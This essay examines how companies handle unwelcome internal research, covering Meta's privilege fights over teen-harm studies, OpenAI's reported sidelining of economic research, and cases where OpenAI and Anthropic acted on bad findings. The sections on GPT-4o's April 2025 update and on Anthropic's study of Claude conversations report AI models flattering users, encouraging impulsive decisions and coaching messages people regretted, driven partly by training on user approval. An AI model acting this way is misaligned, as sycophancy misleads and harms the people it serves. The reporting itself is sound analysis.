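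The crime-fraud exception removes this protection when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia it also covers other misconduct that is fundamentally at odds with how courts are supposed to work. The party that wants the documents has to show probable cause, which is much less than proof.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced federal lawsuits about teenagers' mental health. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that an exception to attorney-client privilege applied. In her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*,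 she wrote that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's potential liability.

The judge wrote in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, not that Meta had committed fraud, and that she had not been asked to decide whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit misconduct. Meta called the exchanges routine discussions between lawyers and their client, and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

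In January 2026 Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through his reasoning. Three of the documents concerned a study called MYST.

| Document | The lawyers' advice, according to Judge Williams | What Judge Kang found |
|---|---|---|
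| 1 and 2 | Remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable | Staff discussed changing the study proposal but in the end kept the wording |
| 3 | Block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Staff discussed redesigning the study with lawyers, and earlier drafts survive |
| 4 | Change a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers see | Staff changed the slides, and earlier versions survive |

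Kang treated the dispute as one about destroying evidence. Meta had kept the earlier drafts, so he ordered it to produce them, and the plaintiffs could compare the versions to see what had changed. A state judge in Los Angeles also rejected the exception that month. She held that a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, or on whether to publish it, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation.

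Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, argued in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that Williams had endangered ordinary legal advice. Company lawyers often warn employees not to write phrases like "this is negligence" in their notes, because one person's loose wording can be mistaken for the company's considered view. They argued that if advice that makes a lawsuit against the company harder to win counts as misconduct, companies can't safely ask how to reduce their legal risks.

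That argument is strong for changes in wording but less convincing for research that lawyers block. Kang's solution works when a lawyer changes "dangers" to "risks", because the old draft still exists. If a lawyer persuades a team not to collect the data, every draft of the proposal may survive, but there are no findings to compare.

In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order, but it didn't say that she was right. It would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

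In August, Gonzalez Rogers found a simpler reason to deny privilege, one that doesn't require the plaintiffs to show wrongdoing. She said that lawyers who comment on ongoing research are giving business advice, which isn't privileged even if it concerns risk. She added that even if a lawyer's instruction is privileged, a researcher can still testify about what a report said before the lawyer changed it.

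This ruling is probably the most useful one for researchers, because much legal review consists of comments on unfinished work. But it is a trial judge's view, and the Los Angeles judge had treated similar advice as privileged.

### The presentation for Instagram's executives

On 25 August 2026 Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang on parts of a chat from 7 July 2023. Lawyers for the states suing Meta saw the full chat during that day's hearing. The chat was about a slide deck that Instagram's well-being team was preparing for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive.

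MLex (2026) reports that at least six lawyers edited the slides. They removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. The team had written that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media, and the lawyers changed this to say that teenagers and parents "care deeply" about it. One employee complained that a lawyer was "tearing apart some of our strongest slides". Another guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. A third thought the aim was "to avoid more facebook files".

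Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. He said legal review helped ensure that executives had the best information available. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design who took part in the chat, said that if the lawyers removed something from the beginning of the deck, the team made sure it appeared later. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram introduced in 2024.

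If Fogu is right, Meta changed its product in response to the finding, even though its lawyers had tried to soften it. The employees' guesses about the lawyers' motives aren't proof, but one of the messages passed on a lawyer's instruction to get the deck "buttoned up" so that it created no litigation risk for Mosseri. That is hard to reconcile with a review concerned only with accuracy. In Morrison and Milliken's theory, executives miss bad news because their staff are afraid to deliver it. At Meta, the staff wanted to deliver it, but the lawyers seem to have worried about the consequences of executives knowing.

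The jury also heard about Take a Break, a feature that prompts teenagers to pause after a set time on Instagram. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes an internal document that put teenagers' use of the feature at 1.8% at one point. Mosseri wrote in a blog post around the launch that more than 90% of the feature's users kept it on. Both figures may be correct, but a parent who saw only the second would think the feature was protecting far more teenagers than it was. Mosseri agreed that Meta had never disclosed the low figure. He said the figure stopped mattering once Meta turned the feature on by default for teenagers in late 2024, which was after the states had sued.

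### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

Meta settled with the states the day after Mosseri testified. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general and to change its apps for teenagers, but admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). One change hides like counts on teenagers' posts by default, seven years after Meta began testing the idea. The District of Columbia joined the settlement, so its court will probably never decide whether Meta used its lawyers' advice to commit fraud.

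In March, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta on consecutive days. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn that verdict, and Meta has appealed. It has since settled with several other plaintiffs, including two teenagers whose case was about to go to trial in October.

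These outcomes don't show how much the internal research mattered. The 2023 chat about the slides hadn't come up in the earlier trials, so it can't have influenced the March verdicts. Meta had other reasons to settle in August, including possible penalties that an early estimate put as high as $1.4 trillion.

Thousands of other lawsuits continue, and the two sides are still arguing about privilege. In March, Meta's opponents complained that it had first listed more than 73,841 documents as privileged and then handed them over months too late (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). Gonzalez Rogers later ordered Meta to check its claims on 300 more. The plaintiffs had told her about Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand for attorney-client privilege. The hats are presumably a joke and prove little. But a company that labels tens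 of thousands of documents privileged and later withdraws the label can keep research from its opponents for a long time, even if it never wins a ruling.

### Liability as a reason not to study harm

Much of the evidence against Meta existed only because Meta had done the research. If it had never measured how many teenagers used its safety features, it would not have had the 1.8% figure to conceal. If courts punish companies for what their own studies show, companies may stop studying harm.

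The strength of this incentive depends on what the company would do with a bad result. Suppose lawsuits over a harmful feature cost a company $100 million for each year the feature stays in use, and written proof that the company knew of the harm raises that by half. If the company never studies the feature and keeps it for five years, it pays $500 million. If it studies the feature and removes it after a year, it pays at most $150 million. If it studies the feature but still keeps it for five years, it pays $750 million. In this example, studying the harm reduces the company's liability if it acts on the findings and increases it otherwise.

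But the example assumes that outsiders can prove the harm without the company's study. If only the company has the data, it may pay nothing if it never studies the harm, while an honest company that does the study and promptly fixes the problem could still pay $150 million for the year before. Outsiders can at least survey teenagers about Instagram or pay people to stop using it. For many questions about chatbots, the evidence is in private conversations that only the company can read in bulk, so AI companies may have even more reason than Meta to avoid this research.

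The law limits this incentive. In negligence cases, a company can be liable for harm it should have known about, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. Research can also help a company in court, and Meta's lawyers used internal documents to show that it took teenagers' safety seriously. Claims of deception are easier to avoid, because they depend on a gap between what a company knows and what it tells people. Mosseri could have narrowed that gap by including the low usage figure in his blog post. But publishing a finding doesn't protect a company from claims by people who say its product injured them, and may give them their best evidence.

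There is good evidence that Meta's lawyers discussed redesigning research because of lawsuits. Nobody outside the company knows how many studies it dropped as a result, but the 180 approvals suggest that it didn't stop doing this kind of research altogether.

Lawmakers could give legal protection to companies that investigate their own mistakes. A 2005 US law keeps certain hospital safety reports out of most lawsuits so that staff will report errors, but patients can still use their ordinary medical records in court. Similar protection would give an AI company less to fear from studying harm, but it would also make hiding the results safer, and the company's users have no equivalent of a medical record to use instead. Such protection would make more sense for companies that publish what they find.

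Another option is to make it harder for companies to avoid learning about harm. Drug companies have to test a medicine before they can sell it, so they can't avoid bad results by declining to look. Meta's settlement with the states does a little to make avoidance harder. According to Scientific American, an independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents to check whether Meta is carrying out the agreed changes, and a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online. However, the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may not find out what the auditor learns.

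## OpenAI's research on the economic and social effects of AI

People close to OpenAI's economists say, mostly anonymously, that the company has avoided some unwelcome findings about AI's effects on jobs and society by having managers decide which questions researchers may study. Such decisions leave much less evidence than edits to a document. When Meta's lawyers edited a slide deck, the earlier versions survived and a court could read them.

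A manager can do this without rejecting a single paper. Suppose a team has 20 ideas for studies but only enough staff for 10, and half the ideas would embarrass the company. If the manager chooses the 10 that seem likely to flatter the company, and guesses with 80% accuracy, the team will publish eight flattering studies and two embarrassing ones. All 10 may be honest and complete. The eight embarrassing studies that the manager passed over were never done, so nobody can find them the way Turner's team found the missing antidepressant trials in the FDA's files.

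### Early labour research and Helen Toner's paper

OpenAI once published research on job disruption fairly readily. In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released "GPTs are GPTs", a study of which jobs language models might affect. "GPTs are GPTs" counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time needed to do it without making the result worse. About 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% more than half, according to a summary by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The researchers published this without a plan for helping those workers.

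The estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI were less awkward for OpenAI than they look, because exposure isn't the same as job loss, and a company that sells AI to employers may be glad to tell investors how much work its products could do. Such research became riskier for the company as voters began to worry about their jobs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less relaxed about criticism from one of the company's own directors. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and two colleagues published "Decoding Intentions", a paper on how companies and governments can show that they mean what they promise. It praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for delaying its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

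According to the *New York Times*, Altman reprimanded Toner and complained to colleagues by email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He thought the paper especially damaging because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as ordinary academic work. Altman's reported complaint was about the damage rather than the paper's accuracy, though most chief executives would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor, and he had some reason to expect advance warning.

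Toner later said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told the *New Yorker* that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove her but had not tried to manipulate anyone. That November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The paper was at most one of several causes, but OpenAI's researchers had now seen how much trouble a few critical paragraphs could cause, even for a board member.

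### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in spring 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) remained, and that they seemed to be "individually giving up". He also said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish about the risks, which discouraged researchers from trying to publish.

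Kokotajlo did not identify a blocked paper, so his account is hard to check. Chris Lehane, now the company's head of global affairs, arrived at about the time Kokotajlo left, so Lehane probably didn't start the change that Kokotajlo described.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for AGI, left that October after more than six years. In a farewell post, he said he wanted to be more independent, to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and to publish more freely. He found it hard to write about everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles.

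Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to place some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but the limits had become too much for him. His account is some of the best evidence about OpenAI's review, because he gave it under his own name and had good reason to defend rules he had helped write.

His complaint could be true even if everyone acted in good faith. If six reviewers each independently have a 90% chance of approving a sensitive paper, and any of them can stop it, the paper has a 53% chance of getting through.

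OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team and moved its members to other parts of the company, Fortune (2024) reported when he left. The team's economists went to the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had worked in the Biden administration.

### Tom Cunningham's departure and Jason Kwon's memo

In December 2025, *Wired* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team in the preceding months.

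One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. He and his colleagues had published a very large study of how people use ChatGPT that month, so at least some of his work was made public. But according to the unnamed sources, he wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. Cunningham declined to comment to *Wired*. He went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

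*Wired* obtained a copy of the reply that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff. Kwon denied that hard subjects were off limits. He argued that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", that people therefore expected it to take responsibility for the results of its technology, and that it should "build the solutions" as well as raise the problems.

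OpenAI's spokesman told *Wired* that the company had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. This may be true even if the team avoids certain questions. No draft that OpenAI refused to publish has become public, so it is unclear whether the team does.

Chatterji reports to Lehane, whom Gizmodo describes as a damage-control expert who worked for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. As Chatterji's boss, Lehane can influence what the economists study without reading any drafts. If he judges Chatterji partly by how useful the team is in Washington, Chatterji has a reason to assign staff to projects that lawmakers will like, and the economists can work out which proposals are worth making. Google made a similar arrangement in 2026 when it moved DeepMind's responsibility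 unit into its policy arm.

Lehane has a respectable argument for this arrangement, which is that economists who work beside the policy staff can get their results to legislators quickly and will hear what legislators are asking. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun that he wanted them to "inform smart public-policy making" rather than do "niche" academic research. But legislators also want to know how much electricity AI uses and who might lose their jobs, so a preference for useful research doesn't explain why OpenAI would avoid those subjects.

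### The five kinds of study

Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay that the *New York Times* had published under another headline on 30 April, gave a more specific account. Citing "multiple sources", whom she did not name, she wrote that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results. She listed five subjects:

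| Subject | What outsiders can do themselves | What they would need from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact of AI | Estimate it from utility filings and chip specifications | Measured use of power and water |
| Gender gap in ChatGPT use | Survey men and women | What each group asks for |
| Urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use | Survey people in different places | Detailed usage by place |
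| How ChatGPT guides career decisions | Pose as jobseekers and compare the answers | The advice it has given to real users |
| Long-run economic forecasts | Make their own | What OpenAI expects its next models to do |

Lehane, speaking to Sun on the record, compared his preference to favouring applied physics over theoretical physics. The analogy suits long-run forecasting fairly well but not the other four subjects. Measuring a data centre's water use, for example, is highly applied research.

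Sun's wording doesn't make clear what happened to each project. "Deprioritize" could mean that nobody began it, that a researcher stopped halfway, or that a finished paper was never published. Saunders takes Sun to suggest that OpenAI made long-run forecasts and withheld them, but Sun doesn't go that far. An unnamed employee who worked with Lehane did tell her that Lehane objected "whenever someone wrote a paper" about a negative aspect of AI, which suggests that at least some drafts existed. The results of the five kinds of study, if there were any, are unknown and might have been reassuring.

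Anonymous claims like these are weaker evidence than documents, but there is some reason to take them seriously. Sun spent two and a half months on the essay and interviewed more than 50 people, as she explains in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*. She also found that people in the industry tended to voice more extreme worries about jobs in private but became optimistic once she started recording. If that is typical, relying only on named sources would make OpenAI's staff look more content than they are.

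OpenAI has published research on the gender gap in ChatGPT use. In their September 2025 study, Chatterji, Cunningham and their colleagues used first names to estimate that about 80% of ChatGPT's early users were men, but that by mid-2025 slightly more than half were women. So the company allowed publication on this subject, at least when the gap was closing. We don't know whether it would have published the same chart if the gap had widened, or whether a later study would have found something less favorable, such as a gap in how much men and women gain from using ChatGPT.

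On the environment, Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, but he offered no supporting study and didn't explain how OpenAI had worked this out. Readers couldn't tell whether the average included long answers, images or the energy used to train the model. A proper study would have had to answer those questions and might have produced a less flattering number.

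The loss is probably greatest for career advice. A researcher can ask ChatGPT the same question as "Emma from a small town" and "James from Boston" and compare the answers, but she can't find out what millions of actual students asked, or how the advice changed after they mentioned their grades or their parents' jobs. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had already fallen by about 20% from its 2022 peak, according to Stanford figures that Saunders cites, so it would be useful to know whether ChatGPT was still advising people to enter the field.

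### Publishing a problem only with a solution

The unnamed employee told Sun that Lehane's rule was that OpenAI would not release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it." The rule attributed to Lehane is much stricter than Kwon's memo because it could delay publication indefinitely. Kwon wanted the company to work on solutions as well as discuss problems, which is compatible with publishing a problem first.

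Publishing a forecast alongside some practical help might do less damage than publishing it alone, because a frightening forecast from OpenAI could help to bring about what it predicts. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work there, told Sun that when chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same, so jobs may disappear sooner than efficiency would justify. Kollmeyer notes that a gloomy scenario from a small research firm had already shaken markets that year.

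The rule also works well when OpenAI can fix the problem itself. If its researchers find that ChatGPT steers girls away from engineering, the company could retrain the model and publish the finding and the fix together a few months later. Security researchers who practise responsible disclosure also give manufacturers time to fix a flaw, but often no more than 90 days, and then they publish whether or not it has been fixed. Without the deadline, a manufacturer could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it.

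Governments would have to address unemployment through taxes, benefits and job training, because OpenAI can't fix it by retraining a model. They can't design these policies well without knowing who is losing work, so holding the finding back until there is a solution keeps it from the people most likely to find one. Governments may also have few other sources for this information. Saunders cites figures from Stanford that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI tripled over a decade to 37%, while the academic share fell to 15%.

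OpenAI does not apply this condition to favorable findings. It announced that AI could save workers 40 to 60 minutes a day without first working out what would happen to workers if their employers then needed fewer of them. If the employee described the rule correctly, it holds unfavorable findings to a stricter standard than favorable ones, which makes the review unfair.

It also doesn't explain the choice of subjects very well. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper on job losses with proposals such as a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund. Sun found the paper vague about how the proposals would be carried out, and OpenAI declined to give her examples of specific legislation it supported. If such a list counts as a solution to mass unemployment, OpenAI could have written a similar one for the urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use.

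### What OpenAI's economists published in 2026

Some of the research OpenAI's economists published in 2026 was unwelcome. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), released by OpenAI in April, sorted more than 900 American occupations by whether AI could do much of the work, whether the work would still need a person, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep everyone employed.

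| Category | Share of jobs | Unemployment rate, early 2024 | Unemployment rate, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Will grow with AI | 12% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The 18% comes to about 27 million jobs. Richmond also warned that the 24%, roughly another 35 million, "may see declining employment". She stressed that these were not forecasts of job losses. Still, a company that refused to publish bad news about jobs would not have released these figures. OpenAI did, however, publish them with policy proposals for each category, as Lehane's reported rule would require.

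OpenAI presented the findings more gently than Richmond did. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's summary, filed under "Global Affairs", describes the 24% as "likely to reorganize" and does not mention that employment in those jobs may decline. It says only that AI could reduce the labour needed for "some activities". When Richmond extended the work to Europe in June, OpenAI announced it under the title *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity*. OpenAI softened the findings but did not suppress them, since both full reports are public. However, far more people will read a summary than a methodological appendix.

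The classification depends heavily on estimates of demand. Suppose AI lets bookkeepers do the same work in 10% less time, and their clients pay 10% less. If clients then buy 5% more bookkeeping, employers need about 5.5% fewer bookkeepers (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). If clients buy 15% more, employers need 3.5% more bookkeepers. Richmond got her demand estimates by asking GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own model, and acknowledged that they were the least directly observed part of the framework. Small errors in them could move millions of jobs from one category to another, though nobody has shown that using the model biased the result in OpenAI's favour.

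The unemployment figures can't show whether AI is keeping young people out of work. The rate rose most in the jobs that AI affects least, which looks reassuring, but Richmond categorized unemployed people by their most recent occupation, and graduates who have never had a job don't have one. OpenAI did caution in its summary that early effects might appear in hiring and entry-level jobs rather than in the unemployment rate.

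In August OpenAI published a report on how companies use ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, found several unflattering details in it. A small table on page 35 showed no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff used AI. A chart showed that total business use was flat from about October to December 2025. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had paid two of the five authors, professors at Columbia and Wharton, as contractors.

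The revenue result is less damaging than it sounds, because the figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT and so can't show whether it made anyone money. Forlini wondered why OpenAI hadn't compared revenue after adoption, which is what customers most want to know. Perhaps OpenAI didn't have the data yet. But that comparison is also the most likely to produce a really unwelcome answer, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed it.

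OpenAI also chose an optimistic reading of results that could support a more pessimistic one. In July, Chin and Richmond (2026) reported in *Work at the Frontier* that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concerned tasks outside the user's own occupation. They suggested that AI may broaden people's roles. That benefits a marketing manager who can now design her own posters, but it may not benefit the designer she used to hire. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, highlighted shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Economists writing for Brookings had earlier found that workers in the more exposed occupations on an online freelance market lost about 2% of their contracts and 5% of their earnings.

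In October, OpenAI gave up some control over the research agenda by releasing data on 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries for anyone to download. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes the data. Outsiders can now study questions that Lehane might not have chosen, as long as the data's categories cover them. They can't learn much about career advice or rural users from totals by country and activity.

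### The Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI went further in inviting outside economists to work with its data. OpenAI (2026) launched its Economic Research Exchange in June, promising "credible, independent evidence" on how AI affects workers and firms. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. It said it would not share people's conversations.

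Three of the subjects that Lehane had reportedly sidelined came back in some form. OpenAI invited proposals on who isn't benefiting from AI and why, which could cover women and rural users, and on how AI changes students' career preparation. It also asked about job displacement. Environmental impact was not on the list, which OpenAI said wasn't exhaustive. The press coverage may have changed some minds, or the economists may have wanted to study these subjects all along and found a way to do it.

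The researchers keep control of their study design and analysis, but must coordinate publication with OpenAI to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary reasons for review, but "appropriate context" could mean anything from adding a sentence about the sample to weeks of argument over whether a result sounds too negative. OpenAI set no deadline for its review and named nobody to settle disagreements. Each team must produce at least one written output, but a memo counts, so a team could meet its obligations without publishing anything.

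OpenAI also chose the projects partly by how well they fitted its own economists' priorities. Its choice of people is fairly encouraging, because it suggests the company wasn't looking only for enthusiasts. The 14 teams it lists include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, who had found with Emilie Vestergaard that chatbots had barely changed the pay or hours of Danish workers.

The projects last between two months and a year, so it is too early to draw conclusions from missing results. Because OpenAI has named the 14 teams, outsiders will be able to count how many have published by late 2027, which nobody can do for its internal research. They can also ask the teams that haven't published what happened, although nondisclosure agreements may limit the researchers' answers.

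## Findings that OpenAI and Anthropic acted on or published against their own interest

OpenAI and Anthropic have acted on or published some unwelcome findings. OpenAI has withdrawn a version of ChatGPT because of one, and Anthropic has published several results that make its chatbot, Claude, look bad. In some of these cases, the public already knew about the problem. The company's decision is harder to explain in the others, where it could probably have kept quiet without anyone noticing.

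### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version praised users excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

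The fault came from training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to reward the model for answers that scored well. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review published a week after the release, OpenAI wrote that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

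OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. It ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, point out that Anthropic developed one in 2022.

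Their investigation for the *New York Times* draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the new version HH. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

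OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery on Slack and reported something vaguer through the formal process. OpenAI says it launched the model because users liked it. It lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure, but doesn't mention that HH brought people back more often, which was the most commercially valuable result.

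OpenAI's data from real users didn't contradict its testers. People tend to like flattery and come back for more, so a model with this fault would be expected to get good ratings. OpenAI's managers could say the user data gave them good reason to discount a few people's impressions, but Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over those impressions. NASA's managers had likewise given numbers more weight than their engineers' judgement before the Challenger launch.

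A/B tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and they might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged their delusions.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI had rejected the testers' finding before the launch, but acted on it within days after users reported the same problem.

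The previous version of ChatGPT, known inside OpenAI as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say these included GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It therefore made GG the default again, and didn't release a less sycophantic replacement, GPT-5, until August.

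The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, and HH was available too briefly to explain many of them.

In its review, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known faults. The review doesn't say who decides whether to launch when testers' concerns conflict with the metrics.

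The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The new rules would have supported a tester who objected to a popular update that month, but her objection would have conflicted with that goal.

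### A study that OpenAI published but was slow to use

OpenAI had better evidence than a vibe check before it released HH. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The researchers expected the chatbot's realistic voice to matter, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show how far heavy use caused this, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

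The researchers published the result in March 2025. One idea from the study was to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea, then returned to it months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

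Nobody seems to have suppressed the findings. The paper was public, and the people who ran ChatGPT could read it, but for months it didn't change the product. A break reminder also works against a target for daily use, so it needed somebody senior to argue for it. The researchers' hesitation resembles the silence that Milliken and her co-authors found in their interviews, except that these researchers had already published their results.

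### Claude users who handed over personal decisions

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or let Claude make personal decisions for them.

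To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and checked for signs of actual harm, such as regret.

Severe cases were rare. The model flagged the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

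In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, users had apparently acted against their own values under Claude's influence. In about 50 of these cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. One wrote "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it were more common, at 0.048%, but most of these people kept believing it. Regret is therefore a poor measure of total harm, and people who do regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

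Two further results were more awkward for Anthropic. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after Anthropic released new models in May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the models, because the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The risky conversations also received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval may be training it to have such conversations. OpenAI had run into much the same problem with HH.

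The percentages are best read as rough estimates because they depend on how well the model judged the conversations. Its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a weak test on a four-level scale. Rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating in all but the severe cases.

### Programmers who learned less with AI

The other study from January 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), was a small experiment on whether programmers who use AI learn less from their work. According to Anthropic's summary, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them knew. One randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

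The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

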